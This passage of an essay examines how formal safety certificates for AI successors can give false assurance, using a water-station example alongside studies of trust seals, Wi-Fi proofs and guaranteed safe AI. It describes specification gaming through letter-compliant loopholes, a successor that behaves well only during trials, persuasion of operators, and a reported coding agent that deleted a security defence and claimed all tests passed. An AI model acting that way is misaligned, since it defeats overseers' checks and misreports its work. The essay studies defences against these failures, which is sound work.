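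A proof checker rejects a proof with missing steps, so a machine-checked proof could not have reached the customer as incomplete as the Nimrod safety case was. But the checker accepts any assumption in the world model, including one that nobody has examined. The speech quotes a witness to an earlier rail inquiry who had seen the same limit in human auditors. They followed the paperwork but seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

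### Websites with a seal of trust

Nimrod is a single case, but Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million of the most visited websites, some of which displayed a seal from a certifying organisation. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave a fresh email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

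| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

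Edelman blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants wrote about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. In ten years it had reportedly revoked two certifications. Since January 2003 it had received 3,416 complaints and had not required any site to change anything. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its sites did better. But that result depends on three bad sites and could be chance, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate is in the opposite direction.

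A proof checker takes no fee and doesn't rely on what the successor's developer writes on a form, so this explanation doesn't carry over directly. Edelman's test of a useful seal does. Seeing a seal should raise a person's trust only if:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe fails this test, since about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had its seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A sound certificate for the rule about V passes the test for plain breaches, because a successor that would break the rule can't get one. For letter-compliant violations, a successor that would open W can get the certificate as easily as one that would wait, so the operators should be exactly as worried about W after seeing the certificate as they were before. They might worry more if developers with something to hide are keener to get certificates, as the owners of untrustworthy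 sites seem to have been.

Some of the bad sites may not have broken any of TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how much email a site could send or whether its downloads could contain advertising software. One certified site, maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts. An email address given to the site received 485 messages a week, and the site's privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses to other companies. Edelman observes that users seem to treat a seal as a sign of good business practices generally, without knowing what the rules cover. Operators who read "proven safe" on a certificate about V would make the same mistake.

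This is better evidence that certificates raise trust than that they make people careless. Edelman cites research by Baye and Morgan in which online merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. He did not measure whether anyone took fewer precautions on a site because it had a seal.

In January 1998, none of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites were. Edelman judged the earlier members by how they behaved at the time of the study, so some may have changed in the meantime. He suggests that users are slow to learn and keep judging a seal by the sites that had it first. In an announcement of the research, Edelman (2006) writes that a dubious site can show the same seal that users have seen on dozens of legitimate ones.

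Certified successors could build a reputation in the same way. The earliest would be the weakest, and some would have clean records only because they could not find W. The operators might then trust certificates in general, and extend that trust to the first successor whose planner can find W.

### "No attacks in 14 years & proven secure"

Vanhoef and Piessens, who discovered the 2017 attack on Wi-Fi, thought the protocol's formal proofs might have done some harm. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), they write that formal proofs "may in fact be counterproductive", because once somebody has verified a protocol, other researchers may lose interest in auditing the programs that implement it.

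They offer this as a possibility and give no measurements, but Vanhoef's slides for a December 2017 talk of the same name include one anecdote. At his doctoral defence in July 2016, someone asked him whether WPA2, which he recommended, was really secure. He replied, according to the slides, "Seems so! No attacks in 14 years & proven secure." Both the proof and the long record without attacks had reassured him, but he still found the attack within about a year.

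The handshake that devices use when they move from one access point to another offers a rough comparison. It had the same weakness but no formal security analysis. If the proof had discouraged auditors from examining the main handshake, we might expect someone to have found the weakness in the unproven one first, but nobody did. This is only slight evidence against the worry that a proof reduces scrutiny, because the unproven handshake is newer and based on the proven one, so people may have trusted it by association.

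Vanhoef and Piessens used a model checker, a program that explores every state of a formal model, to prove that a client with their repair never installs the same key twice, but they cautioned that real programs might not match the model. The paper describes version 2.6 of wpa_supplicant, a Wi-Fi client common on Linux, as already working in the repaired way. By December the slides listed that version as still vulnerable.

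*Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018), which describes further attacks, still concludes that formal modelling would help to secure both the standard and the programs that implement it. Green, who also wrote about the failure of the original proofs, ends *Falling through the KRACKs* by calling urgently for more machine-assisted verification.

A direct test would give reviewers the same faulty program with and without a "verified" label, and compare how long they searched and what they found. No such experiment seems to have been published. The programmer who hid lean-zip's theorems from the testing agent did not repeat the run with them visible, so nobody knows whether seeing them would have made the agent give up early. Running the test both ways would take little effort, and the results would matter to any parent that uses AI systems to review its successors.

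### What a proof tells reviewers

In *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, Galois answers the worry about complacency by arguing that a proof should discourage further work, but only in the area it covers. It compares finding bugs to pressing air bubbles out from under an adhesive sheet. Someone who has smoothed one corner completely can tell the next person to ignore it, while someone who has poked at bubbles here and there has little useful to pass on. Complacency sets in when readers think a proof covers more than it does. Galois, which sells verification, admits that researchers, afraid the exact result will sound dull, encourage this by writing that they have "proved this protocol secure".

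The reply is sound in principle, but the Wi-Fi case supports it poorly. The limits of the handshake proof had been public since 2005, but Vanhoef and Piessens write that they noticed the mismatch between the model and reality only by reading real code. Fonseca and colleagues' testing toolkit is a better example because it directly tests the assumptions behind a proof. Proving can also find faults by itself. An earlier formal analysis by He and Mitchell found a way to block Wi-Fi connections, and the designers improved the handshake before the final standard.

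Some people who want to use formal methods for AI security describe verification as one slice of Swiss cheese. Every layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A proof can make one program solid without closing the holes elsewhere. These advocates therefore want proofs mainly for ordinary software that a dangerous AI system would have to get past, such as the programs that control remote access to computers. They don't expect anyone to write a specification of human values that would survive a determined search for loopholes. (Others hope for much more from proofs.)

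The layered view supports certification only if the other layers stay in place, and an operator who treats the proof as the whole defence removes one of them.

There is also a limit to how much harm relaxed checks can do. If the operators stopped checking altogether, 4% of certified successors would fail undetected. Without the proof, if the original checks catch a share b of failures, 10% × (1 − b) of successors fail undetected. This is at least 4% when b is 60% or less. In that case, the proof can't increase the number of missed failures, however much the operators relax their checks, provided that the numbers of failing successors stay the same.

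Part of the false-assurance argument is that a proof leads the parent to check its successor less carefully. This matters only if the parent's checks were good to begin with, so the argument is strongest when the successor is only slightly more capable than its parent. Parents want proofs most when they can't follow what a successor is doing, but a parent whose successor is far beyond its understanding may have very little checking to give up.

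The harm from wider powers has no such limit. Suppose the original checks would have caught only 20% of failures, leaving a failure rate of 8%. With a proof and no checks, the rate is 4%. The proof halves the expected harm, but a successor that controls more than twice as much could cancel the whole benefit. The operators might also install a planner because it is certified, when they would otherwise have rejected it. In that case the fair comparison is with the old controller, which would have burst the pipes about once in five years.

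### The operators' choices

Some parts of the argument are true of any proof. As long as the trusted base works, the remaining failures lie where nobody proved anything. A successor that would open W can also have the same certificate as a sound one. Neither fact increases expected harm by itself, because W was available before anyone wrote the proof.

Some extra trust is also justified, because the share of sound successors in the example rises from 90% to 96%. Whether the operators trust the successor more than that depends largely on how somebody describes the certificate to them. If they hear "proven safe", they are more likely to forget about W than if they hear "never sends V an open command while S reads above 5", which might lead them to ask about the other valves. Haddon-Cave passes on similar advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at York, who wanted safety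 cases to argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe".

The operators decide what to do with their trust. Suppose the night shift has been spending half its time reading the log for breaches of the rule about V. The proof makes most of that work unnecessary, though the shift must still watch for faults in the hardware and the rest of the trusted base. If the shift spends the freed time measuring pressure in the town's pipes, it might catch 90% of the remaining failures, up from 75%. The certificate would then have reduced missed failures from 1% to 0.4% without any extra staff.

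Some institutions probably won't do this. While BAE Systems was working on the Nimrod safety case, the part of the Ministry responsible for supporting the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. An organisation under such pressure will be tempted to treat a certificate as permission to cut the staff who watch for failures. Nimrod, the trust seals and Wi-Fi make this a reasonable fear, but none of the three cases shows that people relaxed enough to outweigh the benefit of a real proof.

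## Ways to narrow the gap

The town would be safer if fewer harmful actions satisfied the formula, or if the successor gained less by finding them, no matter how the operators use the time that a proof saves them. Researchers have proposed both kinds of remedy. The most ambitious is a plan for certifying AI systems in general.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that a dangerous AI system should come with a guarantee built from three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions produce effects. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The proposal was inspired by older engineering, such as bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges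 built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, so the formula about valve V would not satisfy them. At the pumping station, they would write the specification in terms of the pressure in the town's pipes and model every route by which water can get there. That would deal with the bypass valve W, the offline sensor and the fire service's controller. But they admit that it is hard to write a specification without a substantial gap between what people specified and what they intended. They suggest using several specifications at once, so that an action has to satisfy all of them. If three specifications each missed one violation in ten, and their omissions were independent, all three would miss only one violation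 in a thousand. Specifications by the same three operators would probably share omissions, though, and a planner gains from finding the actions that all three permit.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach shifts the problem instead of solving it, since somebody still has to show that the world model is close enough to the world. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several, but would rather people put that effort into listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't occur. Another critic cites the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs would not make its software fail, but nobody proved that it would land safely, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in such missions.

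Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small modern neural network is far too large for existing tools to verify. The proposal's defenders mostly agree. Instead of verifying the network, they would add a "gatekeeper" that lets the network's actions reach the world only if each comes with a proof. The station's gate is a very simple gatekeeper.

The exchange most relevant to capable successors was about bridges. One of the 2024 paper's authors argued that precise design rules keep millions of bridges standing, and that a proof checker could confirm that an AI's design follows every rule. A reader replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. The author accepted that current engineering rules would probably not withstand a powerful adversary,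 and proposed proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of adversaries. This is a good answer if the class is broad enough. The proofs would cover W if the class included adversaries who can send any command to any valve, but not if it included only those who can send commands to V.

### Where the programme stood in 2026

The main public funder of this work, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since narrowed its aims. ARIA put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme set out to show AI systems running things like energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

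In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper and now directs the programme, moves the £18 million set aside for that strand into tools for modelling and proof. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme, which ends in 2027, has turned to cybersecurity. According to its web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, it is funding eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned second round on physical systems. Ammann's list of possible applications still includes water and wastewater operations.

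According to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple is now a technical adviser to the programme and has taken up a different approach to AI safety, based on moral realism. This is weak evidence against guaranteed safe AI, because the programme said it changed course due to the speed of AI progress and reported no failed attempt at a guarantee.

Proofs about software have become much easier to produce. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Alcides Fonseca describes several new verification ventures, one of which involves Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. Ammann writes that as proof scales up, trust comes to depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions",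 which people will have to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar point. The two sides still disagree about how far anyone can improve specifications and assumptions for systems that act in the physical world.

### Listing what the agent may do

The rule about V forbids one thing and permits everything else. The operators could reverse this and permit only what they have listed:

G( the agent sends command x → x is on the list )

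A short list for the station might be:

- start or stop either of the two pumps
- open or shut the inlet valve of any storage tank
- open V while S is working and reads 5 or less

The gate would have to control every output the agent has, including its network connections. The successor then could not open W, call on the fire service's controller or program a spare computer, because none of these is on the list. This would hold even if the operators didn't know that W exists.

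One of the 2024 paper's authors applies the same idea to machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds had objected that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The author replied that the machine would only need to check each sequence against a list that a biosafety board had approved.

But the list also excludes good ideas, such as using the neighbouring district's pumps to lower the pressure in the main. The successor can't do this until the operators add it to the list, and they may never think of it.

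A more capable successor can't add to the list, but it can combine the entries in new ways. With ten permitted commands and one choice a minute, there are 10^60 possible sequences in an hour. Some could be harmful even though each command in them is harmless. When a valve shuts suddenly, the moving water behind it stops and the pressure jumps. The rise is roughly the density of water, times the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe, times the drop in the water's speed:

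1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1 m/s = 1,000,000 pascals = 10 bar

A planner that switched quickly between tanks to save electricity could therefore burst the old pipes using only the inlet valves, without touching V. The operators are still better off than before, when they could not simulate a valve they had forgotten. They can now simulate combinations of ten known commands and limit how fast a valve may shut.

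The entries must also be narrow. A persuasive successor could use even a harmless-looking entry, such as "Send the operators a message", to talk the operators into opening W themselves.

### Margins for doubt

The world model can also allow for its own errors. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to overestimate what might happen wherever it is unsure. In place of "the reading equals the pressure", the station's model might assume that the true pressure could be up to 0.5 bar above the reading, that it could rise by 0.2 bar a second, and that V takes five seconds to shut. To keep the pressure at V from passing 5 bar before the valve has shut, the gate must require:

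s + 0.5 + (0.2 × 5) ≤ 5, so s ≤ 3.5

The model should also allow for any pressure when S is offline or reads implausibly low. A proof would then succeed only if the gate kept V shut, so the offline-sensor trick would stop working. The drawback is that the town would have to wait for water on evenings when the main is at a safe 4 bar.

Ammann adds run-time monitoring, which checks whether observations still fit the world model while the system runs, and describes systems with a backup controller on standby. The operators could put a gauge on the town's side of the valves and hand control to the old controller whenever the gauge reads above 5. The guarantee was always conditional on the world model, so a monitor that checks the model is useful even though one critic remarked that nobody would need it if the guarantee were real. At the station, however, the monitor would react only after high-pressure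 water had entered the pipes.

Margins protect less well against a planner that looks for their limits. Suppose S is wrong by more than 0.5 bar for one second in every thousand, or about 86 seconds a day. The old controller would rarely open V in one of those seconds. A planner that learned to predict them from the weather or the pumping schedule could open V in many of them, because the gate lets it open V when S reads low. The operators therefore can't set the margin from the old controller's records alone.

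### Trying to break the wording

Programmers test a specification by making small faults in a correct program and checking whether the specification rejects the faulty versions, which they call mutants. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give an example with a short program that turns capital letters into small ones and small into capital, and leaves other characters alone. They took 33 mutants and measured the share that failed verification under three specifications, all of which the correct program satisfies:

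| Specification | Share of mutants that fail |
|---|---|
| Empty: any result is acceptable | 0.09 |
| Weak: a small letter must become some capital letter | 0.36 |
| Exact: states the right result for every character | 0.94 |

The scores, which come from an earlier benchmark called FormalBench, rank the specifications correctly but are hard to interpret on their own. The empty specification scores above zero because the verifier fails on some mutants for reasons unrelated to the specification. The exact specification scores below 1 because two mutants behave just like the original. Readers also can't tell from a score of 0.36 what to repair.

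Misu and colleagues' tool, Spec-Harness, therefore measures separately whether a specification's conditions on a program's inputs and its conditions on the outputs are too strict or too loose. They applied it to almost 15,000 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Only 35.6% both held on at least three-quarters of the valid runs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong outputs. Houdini, an older tool, had the most specifications accepted, usually because they required inputs that cannot occur, so the output conditions never applied. A rule about V that took effect only when S read both above 5 and below 3 would be just as easy to prove.

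When Misu and colleagues let AI agents see these measurements while working, the agents wrote better specifications. OpenAI's Codex reached the same standard on 75% of tasks in one benchmark, up from 60%. Claude Code improved too, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier, partly because stronger specifications are harder to prove.

The operators could test the rule about V by starting from an acceptable evening, with the main at 8 bar and both valves shut, and making one change at a time that lets the water reach the town. Opening V violates the rule, but the three known workarounds don't, so the rule catches only one of the four changes. The operators can use the three it misses to see what needs fixing.

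The value of such a test depends on the mutants used. If a rule catches all 300 mutants picked at random, the operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of mutants of that kind would escape it, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. But a successor that searches ten million options needs only one that escapes. The best source of mutants may be the successor's own planner, which the operators could run in a simulation with the goal of bursting the pipes without breaking the formula. This search would be as wide as the one the operators are worried about if the planner tries as hard and the simulation includes W.

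### Asking the people who wrote it

Mutation tests need someone to decide which outcomes are wrong. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

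Lahiri uses the term "intent formalisation" for turning informal wishes into statements a machine can check. One system that does this, TiCoder, has a language model write several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which answer is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short programming problems.

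A similar tool at the station could compare the formula about V with a second candidate, "the pressure on the town's side never exceeds 5 bar". It would find that the two formulas differ when V is shut, W is open and the main is at 8 bar, and show the operators that case to judge whether it is acceptable. They would immediately say no, and the tool would discard the first formula. The operators can make this judgement without reading any logic, and before anything has gone wrong.

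The method fails when all the candidate formulas share an omission. If every formula was about V, none would differ over W, and the tool would not generate a question about it. A more capable model can help by proposing more varied candidates. But a more capable successor also has options that the operators can't evaluate from a short description, and if they misunderstood a question and answered it confidently, their error would go into the specification.

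### Proving that a task contradicts itself

An agent has a particular reason to look for loopholes when it cannot satisfy its instructions legitimately. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a programming agent that was told to preserve a security defence, although a corrupted test could pass only if the defence was removed. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

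SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before the agent starts. One AI agent reads the task description and writes a formal specification without seeing the tests. Another turns the tests into formal requirements, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no program f can satisfy both:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of them with GPT-5.6 Sol and detected 72.8% with Claude Fable 5, some without a full proof. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly cleared 8.1% of the corrupted tasks when it used SpecGuard, against 39.8% when it just read the task and gave a verdict. This comparison slightly favors SpecGuard, because it gave no verdict on about a third of the tasks. Plain reading found slightly more of the conflicts, about 60% against 57%. SpecGuard adds evidence that other people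 can check, and a warning when it can't reach a verdict.

The proof concerns the formal versions of the description and the tests, and Lean can't check whether those versions are faithful to the originals. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 successful cases and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. SpecGuard found nine of 22 real conflicts from public software projects, eight of those nine with Lean proofs.

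At the station, a check like this could show that, on an evening when the main stays at 8 bar, the tanks can't be filled by midnight unless high-pressure water enters the town. The operators could then relax that target before the successor began looking for a way to meet it. But the check would not find W on an ordinary evening, because the rule about V requires less than the operators want without contradicting it. To find W, they would need to have the prover search for an action that satisfies the rule but violates a separate formal statement of their intent. That works only if the separate statement covers something the rule left out.

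### Searching less hard

Besides changing or testing the constraint's wording, designers can limit how hard the successor optimizes. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those competent people would draw up. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution instead of choosing the highest-scoring plan.

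Suppose the station's operators would produce these plans on a high-pressure evening (the numbers are invented):

| Plan | How often the operators would choose it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open W at 8 bar | 0.01% | 99 |
| Wait for the pressure to fall, then open V | 30% | 60 |
| Run an expensive pump at once | 69.99% | 40 |

An ordinary planner opens W every time. With q at 1%, the quantilizer keeps all of W's 0.01% and fills the remaining 0.99% with plans to wait, so it opens W on one in a hundred such evenings. It scores 60.4 on average, compared with 46.0 for the operators.

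The quantilizer limits harm without anyone having to say what the harm is. Keeping a fraction q and scaling it up to a full distribution makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any kind of harm:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

If opening W bursts two pipes, the operators would burst an average of 0.0002 pipes per evening and the quantilizer 0.02, which is 100 times as many. The limit is the same however clever the planner is, which isn't true of any of the remedies above. The parent could also ask for a proof that the successor samples in this way.

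How well the limit protects depends on q and the trusted distribution. At a q of 0.01%, the quantilizer would open W every time. Even at 1%, it is more likely than not to have opened W at least once after 69 such evenings, whereas the operators would take about 6,900 to reach the same odds. The quantilizer also has to choose whole plans, because choosing three commands separately with q at 1% could make a harmful sequence a million times as likely. For a job that no person has ever done, there may be no trusted distribution to start from.

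The method also gives up much of a capable successor's value. The successor will almost never use a brilliant plan that the operators would almost never have thought of, whether that is opening W or borrowing the neighbouring district's pumps. A parent competing with other parents would have an incentive to keep lowering q.

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the agent treat its stated objective as evidence of what its designers wanted. The designers chose the objective because it worked in the situations they had in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they would want in other situations. In the standard example, designers reward a robot for crossing grass and dirt efficiently, in a world without lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it can't infer from its objective whether lava is acceptable, so a cautious robot goes around.

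The successor could read the rule about V in the same way. Perhaps the operators care about V itself, or perhaps they care about the town's pipes. On every day they had in mind, the two purposes called for the same rule, so the rule can't tell the successor which is right. Let p be the probability that the operators care about the pipes, and suppose bursting them would then count as −1,000. Opening W is worth 99 if they care only about V, so the successor should wait whenever:

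99 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p < 60, which means p > 3.5%

The successor needs only a slight suspicion about the rule's purpose to leave W alone. A more capable successor knows more about towns and pipes, so it will assign the right purpose a higher probability. But it can weigh only the purposes it has thought of. If it never considers that the operators might mind slow wear on the joints, it could hold V open at 4.9 bar for a month with complete confidence. A proof could show that the successor does this calculation, but not that the operators' real purpose is among those it weighs. The successor must also act on what it infers, which depends on whether training for intent works.

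### Judging schemes afterwards

Evelyn Gregory lost because judges could look beyond the wording of a statute, and many countries have since written general anti-avoidance rules that give this power explicitly. Under Britain's 2013 rule, the tax authority can cancel the benefit of an arrangement if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the tax provisions concerned. Officials must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. The rule applies even to schemes that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed it.

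The operators could add a similar clause to the rule about V, forbidding the successor from using any plan that brings about what the rule exists to prevent. A panel of engineers would read the logs each morning and penalise any breach. The clause would cover W, the fire service's controller and whatever comes next.

It works only if the panel can understand what the successor did. Tax officials have months to study a scheme, and other tax advisers can explain it to them. A successor's plan might consist of thousands of small commands with no obvious purpose. As with the lock on the bypass, a penalty of 50 points deters the successor from opening W only if the panel recognises at least 78% of such plans. If it recognises only 30%, the penalty must rise to 130, and if it recognises none, no penalty is large enough. The operators could use another AI system as the judge, but they would need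 to trust that system's understanding and honesty.

A judgement the next morning also comes too late to protect the pipes. Taxpayers can sometimes ask for a ruling before they act, and the operators could require the successor to do the same. It would submit its plan in the afternoon, and the panel would reject anything it couldn't follow. The successor would gain nothing from an incomprehensible plan and the town would not be harmed, although the panel would also reject some excellent plans. No proof checker can decide what is reasonable, but a certificate could establish that the successor never acts without the panel's approval signal. The operators would then have to make sure that only the panel can send that signal.

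### Certificates that expire

Most certificates say nothing about when to stop relying on them. The operators could instead require each one to list its assumptions in plain words and to lapse when any of them stops being true. For the rule about V, the list might include:

- V is the only valve between the main and the town
- no other controller can send V commands
- the program running is the one that the proof describes
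- the planner considers no more than 10,000 options per evening

Writing the first line would probably have led someone to mention W. The third line addresses a problem Ammann raises: people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them. A digital fingerprint of the program can help, since it changes whenever the program does. Letting the rule lapse also keeps later controllers from inheriting it after someone has replaced the valve it covers.

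The last line ties the certificate to capability. Suppose again that one option in ten million is a violation that outscores waiting, and that the planner samples options at random. If it considers 10,000 options an evening, it has a 0.1% chance of finding such a violation on any one evening. If the operators simulate 1,000 evenings before they renew the certificate, they have a 63% chance of seeing one. They would then probably learn about the gap while it was still unlikely to cause harm, and could fix the rule before allowing a wider search. If they had gone straight to ten million options, the planner would have had the same 63% chance of finding a violation on the first real evening.

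This works only if the simulation includes W and the planner behaves the same way in a trial as in use. A successor that recognised the trial could leave W alone until its certificate was renewed. A cap on options also does little to limit a planner that searches in the right direction. The operators would do better to let the certificate lapse after any substantial change to the planner, and after a fixed time even without one.

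Other fields of AI security are moving in the same direction. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI likewise suggest running a system for a limited period, then switching to a safe mode unless someone has verified the system again. At the station, the safe mode is the old controller, so the operators have to maintain it and keep staff who can run it. Otherwise, when a certificate lapses on an evening with low tanks, they will be under pressure to renew it without verifying the new controller again.
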